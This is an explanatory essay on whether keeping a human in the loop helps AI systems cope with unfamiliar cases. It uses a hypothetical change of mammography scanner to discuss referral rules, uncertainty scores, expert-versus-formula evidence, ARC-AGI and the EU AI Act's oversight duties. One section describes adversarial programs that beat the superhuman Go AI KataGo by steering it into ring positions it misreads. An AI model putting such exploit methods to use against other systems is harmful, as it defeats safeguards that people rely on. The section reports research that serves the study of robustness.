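# Human-in-the-loop AI systems and generalisation to unfamiliar situations

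## What a human in the loop does and what is claimed for it

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person takes part in its individual decisions by making, approving or correcting them. In a looser arrangement, called human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Both are common in medicine, lending, content moderation, and the control of vehicles and weapons. Supporters argue, among other things, that somebody ought to answer for a decision that harms a patient or a borrower. They also argue that human involvement improves performance. AI systems learn from past examples and tend to do worse on cases unlike those examples. Supporters say people can cope with the unexpected, so a system with a person in it should keep working where a fully automatic one would fail.

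A hypothetical case makes the performance argument easier to examine. A hospital screens women for breast cancer using an AI system that learned to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from a large archive, nearly all of it from one make of scanner. The hospital then buys a scanner of another make, whose images differ in contrast and grain. How much the staff can do about this depends on their role in the decision.

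### Four ways to share a decision

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises a radiologist by marking a suspicious patch or giving the scan a score. The radiologist, who also sees the scan, decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade outlet, reported on a German study of this arrangement in which 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women and used AI for 260,739 of them. The cancer detection rate was over 17 percent higher with AI, and the recall rate was no worse. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women screened with it may have differed from those screened without it. The study also looked at ordinary screening, so it does not show what happens when the scans change.

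In referral, which papers also call deferral, the AI decides the cases it can score with confidence and passes the rest to a radiologist. This suits screening because most scans are plainly normal. In a study that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported, AI software classed 58.2 percent of ordinary digital mammograms and 68.1 percent of three-dimensional ones as low risk. Its negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who had no cancer, was about 99.8 to 99.9 percent, close to the radiologists' own. A high value is expected because fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer at a typical screening visit, so a program that cleared everybody would also score above 99 percent. If the AI confidently scores a cancer as normal after a change of scanner, no radiologist sees the scan.

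The AI can also act under a person's supervision. Suppose it writes the recall letters. A nurse is in the loop if each letter waits for her approval, and on the loop if the letters go out every evening unless she stops one. The software and her screen may be identical in both cases, but letters she doesn't review are held in the first case and sent in the second. This matters a lot on a busy day, when she may not have time to review them all.

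Correction works more slowly. Radiologists fix the AI's wrong readings, and the supplier trains the next version on the scans with their corrected readings. This may help later patients, but it doesn't help the woman whose scan was misread, because her radiologist has already caught the error. A hospital can run several of these arrangements at once, with the AI clearing some scans, advising on others and learning from the corrections to both.

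### What makes a case unfamiliar

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of generalisation: the transfer of what one has learned in one context to a new and potentially similar one. In machine learning, the word often means something easier. The best-known theory of the subject, the "probably approximately correct" framework, concerns whether a model that learned from a random sample will usually make few errors on new data from the same distribution, such as next month's scans from the hospital's old machine. Ilievski and colleagues note that the mathematics is less settled for data from a different distribution, and the argument for a human in the loop is about those data. Generalisation here therefore means the harder task of performing well on cases that differ from those the learner saw.

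Let x stand for a scan and y for whether the woman has cancer. Pairs of x and y occurred in the training archive with frequencies p(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between those frequencies and the frequencies in the data the AI is used on. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, classifies these shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

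In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x), the chance of cancer given a particular scan, stays the same. The hospital's new scanner is an example, because it changes how the images look but not what counts as a tumour. The textbook describes a start-up that ran into an extreme form of this with a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up took its healthy samples from university students, so a classifier could have separated the sick from the healthy by age, hormones or diet while learning very little about the disease.

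In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, p(y), change, while the appearance of a given condition, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for women with symptoms, and the share with cancer rises from 6 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,000. If the AI catches 90 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women in both groups, the share of cleared women with a missed cancer rises about tenfold, from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 140, even though the AI reads each kind of scan as well as before.

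Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. If a model predicts whether a woman should be recalled, a new guideline that stops recalls for some small, harmless kind of lesion immediately causes concept shift. A single change can cause more than one kind of shift. If the new scanner shows harmless calcium in the shade that the old one gave to tumours, the same pixels now have a different meaning, so the new scanner causes concept shift as well as covariate shift.

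Engineers have remedies that need no human in the loop, but each has a limit. For covariate shift, they can retrain the model with each old scan weighted by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. This fails for kinds of scan that could not have appeared in the archive, because the denominator is then zero. For label shift, they can estimate the new label frequencies from the model's outputs and known error rates, if the model was fairly accurate originally and no new category has appeared. For a sudden concept shift, the only remedy is usually to retrain the model on fresh labels, which in a hospital come from people.

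Some shifts can't be detected from the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" while the pictures stay the same. People can't detect such shifts from the inputs either. A radiologist can apply a new guideline on its first day because she has read about it, since the scan doesn't show that the guideline has changed.

### Two readings of the claim

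The claim that a human in the loop makes AI generalise better can mean that the whole system, including its staff, stays accurate when the cases change, even if the model itself generalises no better than before. It can also mean that the model handles unfamiliar cases better because people shaped its training. Advice, referral and approval affect the whole system, while correction affects the model.

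Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the other. If radiologists catch the model's errors on the new scanner, the model learns nothing from those corrections until someone retrains it. If retraining does improve the model, the improvement remains when no radiologist is checking its output, so it can be tested by running the model alone. Once the supplier has trained the model on corrected scans from the new scanner, those scans are familiar, and good performance on them shows only that the model has learned about that scanner. Testing whether it generalises better requires a third, unfamiliar scanner, on which the corrected model should outperform a comparable model that had no human corrections.

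### The yardstick

A fair test of the whole system compares the human–AI team with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, on the same unfamiliar cases. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues makes this comparison across many experiments. When the team beats both, researchers call it complementarity. This standard is demanding, and advocates of human oversight often point to a weaker result, that accuracy falls less when a person is involved. Invented figures for the hospital show the problem with relying on that result.

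| Share of scans read correctly | Old scanner | New scanner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| Radiologist alone | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Human–AI team | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The team's accuracy falls by five points and the AI's by nine, but the team still reads the new scans slightly less accurately than the AI alone. A small fall in accuracy doesn't show that a method is useful. A coin toss is right on half of all scans whatever the scanner, the patients or the guideline, so it is perfectly robust to all three kinds of shift but useless under each of them. A method that uses more of the information in familiar cases can lose more accuracy when the cases change. For the women whose scans come from the new machine, the accuracy in the middle column matters, not how far it has fallen.

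It is also not enough for the team to outperform the AI working alone, because the human working alone may do better still. If the AI had dropped to 70 percent on the new scanner, with the radiologist at 90 and the team at 82, the team would have beaten the AI by twelve points, but the hospital would have done better to switch the software off.

Using the same cases matters most under referral, because radiologists then receive the scans that the AI found hard. We learn little by comparing their error rate on those scans with the AI's error rate on the easy ones. The baseline must also be a policy that the hospital could adopt, such as "AI alone for all scans from the new machine". No real arrangement could be expected to match a baseline that chooses between the AI and the radiologist on each scan after seeing which was right. Since a missed cancer does more harm than a needless recall,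 a hospital would weigh the two kinds of error instead of counting correct readings. The comparison stays the same, as long as everybody agrees on the weights beforehand.

### Five conditions

For a person's presence to lift the team above that baseline, several things have to go right in the same case.

1. People do better than the AI on unfamiliar cases. They may know something that the model has no input for, as in the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken-leg" case, where one plain fact overrules a statistical prediction. Strictly, they need not do better on average. It is enough that they do better on some of these cases and that somebody can tell which.
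2. Those cases reach them. Under referral this depends on the AI giving a low confidence score to the scans it is about to misread, which is hard to ensure when the scans are of a new kind.
3. Their judgement survives the AI's advice. A radiologist who would have seen the tumour unaided may look past it once the software has marked the scan as normal.
4. The decision rule uses their judgement. If the hospital averages two scores, or lets a radiologist add recalls but never cancel them, a correct human reading can still fail to change the outcome.
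5. They stay attentive and skilled. The AI is right most of the time, so the person who checks it sees few errors and gets little practice at reading without it.

A radiologist corrects the AI's error only if all these conditions hold, so small losses at each step add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI alone misreads 100 of 1,000 scans from the new machine, and that alert, practised radiologists working without it would read 60 of those 100 correctly. Of the 60, 42 reach a radiologist. In 30 of those she keeps to her own reading over the AI's, and in 27 of the 30 the hospital's rule lets her reading decide. Fatigue and lost practice lead to three more misses. That leaves 24 corrected errors out of a possible 60, even though no single step looks like a serious failure.

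The radiologists also sometimes overrule the AI when it has read a scan correctly. If they correct 24 of its 100 errors but wrongly overturn 27 of its 900 correct readings, the team makes 103 errors, three more than the AI alone. Counting only the 24 corrections would make the arrangement look like a success.

How much each condition matters depends on the arrangement. When the AI advises on every scan, all unfamiliar cases reach a person, and the danger is that the advice will sway her judgement. With referral, the radiologist can avoid that influence by reading the scan before she sees the AI's score, but the outcome then depends on which scans the AI refers. A person on the loop must above all stay attentive, because the system carries on unless she intervenes. For correction, the conditions apply indirectly. The people who supply the labels must be right about the unfamiliar scans, those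 scans must be among the ones they correct, and the training must improve the system's performance on other scans too.

### From the Fitts list to the AI Act

The belief that people are more flexible than the machines they work with predates modern AI by decades. A research plan for American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), included a short list that became famous. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full. The list contains six advantages of people over "present-day machines": detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement.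 It also contains five advantages of machines: speed and force, routine repetition, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, deductive reasoning including computation, and doing many things at once.

The case for a human in the loop still rests mainly on improvisation, induction and judgement. Perceiving patterns was also on the list of human strengths, but the hospital bought its software to do that. When psychologists wrote the list, they warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and this warning has held up better than parts of the list.

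Later critics raised other objections, which de Winter and Dodou collect. One is that the list leaves out tasks that neither people nor machines do well. Reading scans in the first weeks with an unfamiliar scanner could easily be such a task. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and machines have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating one part of a job changes what people are good and bad at in the rest. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broad theory of how designers have divided work between people and machines. Even if they are right, a theory about past design choices is not evidence that a particular radiologist will beat a particular AI on a new kind of scan.

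The report containing the list did more than any other document to establish the view that people are good at improvising. In the same report, Fitts and colleagues also expressed doubts about "the suitability of a human operator for most monitoring tasks", and monitoring is the role that a human on the loop fills. People who cite the list as evidence of human flexibility tend to forget these doubts. The chairman of the committee behind the report expected readers to dispute them, along with the corollary that machines might take over the essential responsibility for monitoring.

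J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay on man-computer symbiosis offered another way to picture the relationship between people and machines. A presidential address from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, lists it among the classics of its era. The Fitts list put human and machine abilities in separate columns, while "symbiosis" suggests two unlike partners working closely together. Current writing on human–AI teams uses both ideas. Ilievski and colleagues write that the goal of teaming is for each side to make up for the other's limitations, and they state that humans excel at handling data from outside the familiar distribution while data-driven AI struggles with it. Their perspective paper supports this statement by citing earlier work and does not test humans against AI directly.

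Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and oversight under the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

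Several of the five conditions are recognisable here. Alertness to automation bias protects the person's own judgement, the power to override lets them act on it, and training helps maintain their skill. But an overseer can have all of these abilities and still read unfamiliar scans less well than the AI.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies that were to check compliance were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Medical devices are among the products covered by safety law, so if the hospital's scan reader counts as high-risk, the duties for it start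 in August 2028.

Enforcement will be difficult even then. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the causes of automation bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and the organisation that deploys it. It also argues that automation bias is hard to prove in a given case, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased, correct outcome would have been. Breast screening is one of the easier fields, because a biopsy can show whether a recalled woman has cancer. But when the radiologist and the AI have both cleared a woman, an error may come to light only years later, if a cancer appears.

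## Whether people handle unfamiliar cases better than AI systems

A person can correct an AI system on an unfamiliar case only if she gets it right when the system gets it wrong. Advocates of human oversight tend to take for granted that people can do this, and when vision researchers compared people with the neural networks of 2018 on distorted photographs, people did better. Because AI systems have improved a great deal since then and people have not, the date of each comparison matters.

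### Where a human advantage could come from

The usual explanation starts with how AI systems learn. Training adjusts a model until its average error on the archive is low. That average leaves out errors on scans unlike any in the archive, so training does nothing to reduce them. Ilievski and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning can be expected to generalise only within the area that the observations cover. The model may also rely on a shortcut. In their example, a classifier learns to tell oranges from avocados by colour alone, which would work on most of the fruit but fail on an unripe orange.

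People can form a general idea from a few examples, and they reason about causes as well as correlations. For example, a radiologist knows that a tumour looks white because dense tissue absorbs X-rays. If a new scanner changes the contrast, the physics is still the same, so she can work out roughly what a tumour should look like on its images before she has seen one.

A radiologist reading a mammogram may have facts that the model never receives. She may know that the patient had surgery on that breast last year, or that the technician had trouble with the machine that morning. A better model might learn abstraction and causal reasoning, but it still couldn't use facts that nobody had given it.

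None of this proves that people will do better. Ilievski and colleagues say that machines can find regularities in data too large and complex for people, and that large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples. They list over-generalisation as a weakness of both people and machines. In experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan, people working alone also lost accuracy on unfamiliar cases in two of three tasks.

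### Broken legs and too many exceptions

Psychologists were already arguing about a version of this question in 1954, when Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical formulas. His broken-leg case is the best-known argument on the clinicians' side. In this example, a formula uses a man's habits to predict, with 90 percent probability, that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Statisticians could add a variable for broken legs, but the data would include too few of them to estimate the effect. The formula would also still omit power cuts, funerals and every other rare event that keeps people at home.

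Meehl nevertheless thought that clinicians should seldom overrule a formula. With Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued in *Science* in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so they make more mistaken corrections than good ones. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meehl's remark that no other controversy in social science had such varied studies pointing so uniformly in one direction.

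A hypothetical example shows how an expert with real knowledge can still do worse than a formula. The formula is right about 90 men out of 100, and the expert overrules it for ten of them. Two of the ten have broken legs, and she corrects both predictions. For the other eight she has only a hunch (one looked tired, another had complained about ticket prices), and the formula was right about seven of those. She has removed three errors and added seven, so her accuracy is 86 percent. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks, which is more than five times its overall error rate of 10 percent. The formula is wrong that often for men with broken legs, but rarely for men she picks on a hunch.

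That standard depends on how good the formula is. If its error rate rises to 40 percent because the cases have changed, the formula need only be slightly more error-prone than average on the cases where the expert overrides it, and hunches that used to do harm may start to help. So experts who do worse than formulas on ordinary cases may not do worse on unfamiliar ones. But the expert has to realise that the formula has got worse, and its output may look the same as before.

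### Testing whether experts know something the model doesn't

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simple model in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where X is in the data and U is not. An algorithm can learn to use X precisely. The expert observes both X and U, but only notes whether each is positive or negative. Her forecasts can be less accurate than the algorithm's, yet they contain information about U that no algorithm using X alone could supply. Comparing accuracy would miss this, so the paper introduces a test based on the expert's decisions in cases that are identical in the data.

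Researchers applied the five-step test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score for such patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine entries in the record, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask about them.

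1. For each patient, note the nine inputs, the physician's decision to admit or discharge, and the outcome. A patient counts as having needed admission if she required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.
2. Pair up patients whose nine inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions.
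4. Count the errors in the shuffled decisions, and repeat the shuffle 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

If the physicians knew nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, swapping decisions between patients with identical inputs would make no systematic difference to accuracy. This hypothesis is written Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, meaning that for patients with the same inputs X, the physician's decision Ŷ carries no information about the outcome Y. If the real decisions are more accurate than almost all the shuffled ones, the physicians must have used information beyond those inputs.

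Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only when they treated the two patients differently and the two also fared differently. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 identical pairs. The physicians had got both patients right in 42 of those pairs and both wrong in two. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffles of the decisions did as well as the physicians, which is strong evidence that they knew something that was not in the score.

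The physicians were still less accurate than the simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1. They admitted 86 percent of patients, and 55 percent of their decisions were right, while the rule would have been right 60 percent of the time. The rule would have caught 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, and the physicians caught 99 percent. Both have low accuracy because they err on the side of admission, since sending home a patient with a dangerous bleed is much worse than keeping a healthy one overnight.

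It is less clear how much the physicians' extra knowledge improves predictions. Alur and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Within the groups, the physicians' decisions still carried information about who was at risk. But adding those decisions to the prediction lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison used 724 patients, which may have been too few to detect a modest gain.

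The results for the bleeding patients don't show whether the physicians had better information or better judgement. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) came closer to isolating judgement, because the radiologists and the eight algorithms all had only a chest X-ray to go on. Across 500 X-rays, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were reliably better at detecting a collapsed lung. All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, but three radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of these patients who didn't have one.

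The radiologists, however, missed real cases. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The algorithms called every patient positive, so they were right about 106, while the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. On these results, a hospital would prefer the radiologists only if it considered false alarms at least as bad as missed cases. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour the way radiologists read images.

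Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes cases keep coming from the same distribution, a limit that matters more for unfamiliar cases. After a shift, a physician's extra information might become more valuable because the score has got worse, but it might also mislead her because her own experience is out of date too.

### Distorted photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three well-known neural networks on unfamiliar images. People saw each distorted photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. The networks did the same task after learning from undistorted photographs. People and networks were about equally good when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast, and much better when the images were blurred,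 rotated or covered with random noise.

The researchers then trained new networks on the distortions. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, but the training hardly carried over to others. A network trained on images with black and white speckles performed close to chance on grainy grey noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11 to 14 percent on a type of noise that was not in their training. Guessing gives about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70. This is probably the clearest experimental support for the idea that AI fails in unfamiliar cases that people can handle.

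People's lead over AI systems on unfamiliar images soon narrowed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of unfamiliar images. The best models beat people on 12 of them. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. In most of these, the viewer has to rely on overall shape because the fine detail is missing or misleading. More training data did more to close the gap than any change of design. The early networks had learned from about a million images, while the strongest new ones had learned from 14 million to 940 million.

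The short viewing time and the training data may both have favoured the models. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, whereas a radiologist can look for as long as she likes. Archives of several hundred million images also probably contain many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, so Geirhos and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which images are unfamiliar to models trained on them. This needn't matter to a hospital, because if the archive includes images like those from the new scanner, the software may read them well without any special ability to generalise.

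Models that were robust to one kind of change weren't always robust to another. Some of the 52 models had been trained to resist tiny changes to an image that were designed to fool them. The stronger this training was, the worse they handled ordinary distortions, and rotating the image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50 percent. People and models also tended to make mistakes on different images, even when their overall scores were similar.

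Models from 2021 are much less capable than those from 2026, so the five sets on which people did better don't reliably show where AI systems still perform poorly.

### New puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, measures whether a solver can work out a new rule. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising earlier tasks shouldn't help.

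For several years, ordinary people could manage the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while AI systems mostly failed them. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5 percent. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) examines that result. People again did better than AI systems on a harder second version. At least two people had solved each puzzle in its evaluation sets, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists no system above 3 percent in May 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, held a competition in 2025, and the winning team reached 24 percent on the second version.

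Some of this progress may have come from the puzzles becoming familiar to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC-AGI. The foundation concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

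ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing games, and made the private games unlike the public ones. The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves in a human baseline and a is the number the AI needed, capped for AI systems that beat the baseline. An AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1 percent, and one that never finishes the level scores zero.

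The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. This doesn't mean that a typical person could solve every game. The baseline h is roughly the median number of moves on each level among people who finished it, excluding those who gave up. A score of 100 percent therefore represents the efficiency of people who succeeded, which is a higher standard than average human performance.

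When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent, GPT 5.4 scored 0.20 percent and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10 percent.

The models on that leaderboard all got the same short prompt and no added tools. The foundation keeps a separate community leaderboard for systems with a harness, which is software around a model that can give it tools, instructions or a strategy. Anyone can submit a score there, and the foundation doesn't normally check it.

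The foundation separates scores with a harness from scores without one because a harness can supply the model with human knowledge. In early trials, researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses around a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. The people who wrote that harness had done part of the generalising themselves, and their work helped only where the new game suited it. The score without a harness therefore better measures what a model does by itself in a new setting. Harnesses can still be useful in practice, and the foundation expects the most general ideas behind them to become part of the models.

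*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, took interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps" in how the AI systems of the time explore. A low score at release doesn't show that people will keep their lead, since AI systems also started far behind on the first version of ARC-AGI and o3 later scored 87.5 percent. The interactive games also don't test people's ability to use relevant facts that an AI system lacks, because everything the player needs is on the screen or can be discovered by playing.

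### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program that performs well on average can still fail badly in some situations. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it blundered, not by playing Go well in the ordinary sense.

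In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without computer help.

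These players beat KataGo by steering the game towards one family of positions, and it took a computer to find that family. They are not better than KataGo at unfamiliar positions in general, but in these positions a competent player can see that the ring is in danger, because the rule about surrounded stones applies to a ring as it does to any other shape. KataGo had played enormous numbers of games without learning to apply the rule reliably to rings.

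Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

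The Go result supports the weaker form of the first condition, that people need only do better on some cases. It is less informative about how often such cases turn up. KataGo faces these positions because an opponent looks for them. Fraudsters and people trying to evade content moderation also look for cases that a system handles badly, but nobody chooses the images from a new scanner to fool the software.

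### Which kinds of unfamiliarity still favour people

People's advantage over AI systems is most secure when the unfamiliar element is a fact missing from the AI's inputs, such as a patient's use of blood thinners or a guideline issued that morning. A more capable model does not remove this advantage, but adding the missing information to the inputs can. If a hospital includes each patient's medication list, a physician no longer gains anything by asking about blood thinners, although she may still learn something else from the conversation.

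People may also have an advantage over an AI system when an opponent exploits the system's blind spots, provided they know what such an attack looks like. People were far ahead of AI systems on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. In that test, the task is to work out new rules, and all the necessary information is on the screen. AI systems had already closed much of a similar gap on the first version of the test.

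When the appearance of images changes, how well an AI system does depends heavily on its training data. A model trained on a very broad set of images may read the altered ones better than people do. The hospital's software was trained on scans that nearly all came from one make of machine, so it is more like the networks of 2018 than the best ones of 2021. That is a reason to distrust it on the new scanner, but the radiologists may not do better, since they also learned on the old one. To find out, the hospital would have to test the software and the radiologists on the same scans from the new machine, including enough confirmed cancers to reveal a difference.

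## How unfamiliar cases are recognised and referred to a person

Under referral, the software chooses which scans the radiologist sees, so even if she reads the new scanner's images better than the software does, she can only help with the scans it refers. The software scores how doubtful its reading of each scan is and refers the scan if the score exceeds a threshold. Most of the difficulty is in producing the score, but this section discusses the threshold first because it determines what the score has to measure.

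### When a case is worth referring

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the threshold for machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of the machine's error is greater than the cost of referring it. Let p(y | x) be the model's probability for answer y, given case x. If the model gives its most probable answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y | x). Count an error as costing 1 and a referral as costing c. The rule is then to refer when

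1 − max p(y | x) > c

The penalty c for referring a case has to cover the person's mistakes as well as her time. If a radiologist misreads 10 percent of scans, and her time on each scan counts as 0.02 errors, then c is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the software should refer every scan on which its top probability is below 88 percent.

In screening, missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman. Suppose (the weights are invented) that a needless recall counts as a loss of 1, a missed cancer as 100 and a referral to a person as 0.2. If the chance of cancer is p, the expected loss is 100p for clearing the woman and 1 − p for recalling her. Referral has a lower expected loss than either when p is between 0.2 and 80 percent, so the software should refer a woman even when it is 99 percent sure that she is healthy.

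All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. They can be wrong at the hospital's clinic for women with symptoms, where cancer is ten times as common as in ordinary screening. A scan that means a 0.1 percent chance of cancer in a screened woman means about a 1 percent chance at the clinic, so it should go to a radiologist under the rule above. But the software uses only the image, so it still estimates 0.1 percent and clears the scan.

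### Scores for doubt

The simplest score is the top-class probability, the max p(y | x) of Chow's rule, but an unfamiliar input can raise it. A neural network computes a number for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. With two answers, only the gap g between the numbers matters, and the probability of the leading answer is 1/(1 + e^−g). A gap of 2 gives 88 percent. If the gap is proportional to the brightness of a patch, and the new scanner shows every patch three times as bright, the gap becomes 6 and the probability rises to 99.8 percent, although the image contains no more evidence of a tumour.

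Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, show how badly misleading this score can be. They took a model trained to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia and ran it on comments from Reddit. Of the Reddit comments that the model rated at least 93 percent likely to be toxic, only 58 percent were toxic.

Another approach is to train several models on the same archive from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. The models should agree unless the archive leaves the answer undetermined, in which case chance differences in training lead them to different answers. A version that needs less computation runs one model on slightly altered copies of the scan, such as rotated ones, to see whether the answer changes. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* lists both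 methods among the ways to decide whether to use an AI system on each scan.

A detector that relies on disagreement between models will miss cases where they all make the same mistake. In the chest X-ray comparison by Alur and colleagues, all eight algorithms gave the same false alarm on about 42 images, so such a detector would have referred none of them to a person.

Engineers can also measure how far a case lies from the training data. A one-class support vector machine, for example, draws a boundary around the training cases and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. The user sets roughly what share of the training cases may fall outside. A tighter boundary catches more unfamiliar cases but raises more false alarms. Measuring distance from the training data would probably help detect the over-bright images that the top-class probability missed.

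Distance measures how unusual an image is, though, which is different from how hard it is to read. If the new scanner prints its maker's logo in the corner, the image may be far from everything in the archive and still be easy to read. A faint tumour on the old scanner is hard to read even though the image is close to others in the archive. Distance also can't flag images from the clinic for women with symptoms as unfamiliar, because they look the same as ever.

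Large language models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, so they need other scores. The user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the model generates that figure like any other text, and it need not match the model's accuracy. The user can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, treating "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same answer. Agreement in seven of ten gives a score of 70 percent. This score measures how consistent the answer is. Consistent answers are often correct, but a model that learned last year's guideline may recommend the same outdated dose all ten times.

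### AUROC

The usual measure of a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score indicates higher confidence for a randomly chosen case the AI got right than for a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A score that separates right from wrong answers perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5.

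Suppose the AI got three scans right, with confidence of 99, 95 and 80 percent, and two wrong, with confidence of 90 and 60 percent. These make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except the one that matches 80 percent with 90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The curve in the name plots, for each possible threshold, the share of errors referred to a person against the share of right answers referred needlessly.

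AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold still works. If the new scanner lowers every confidence figure in the example by 15 points, the order and the AUROC stay the same. But with the threshold at 88 percent, the software now refers all five scans instead of two.

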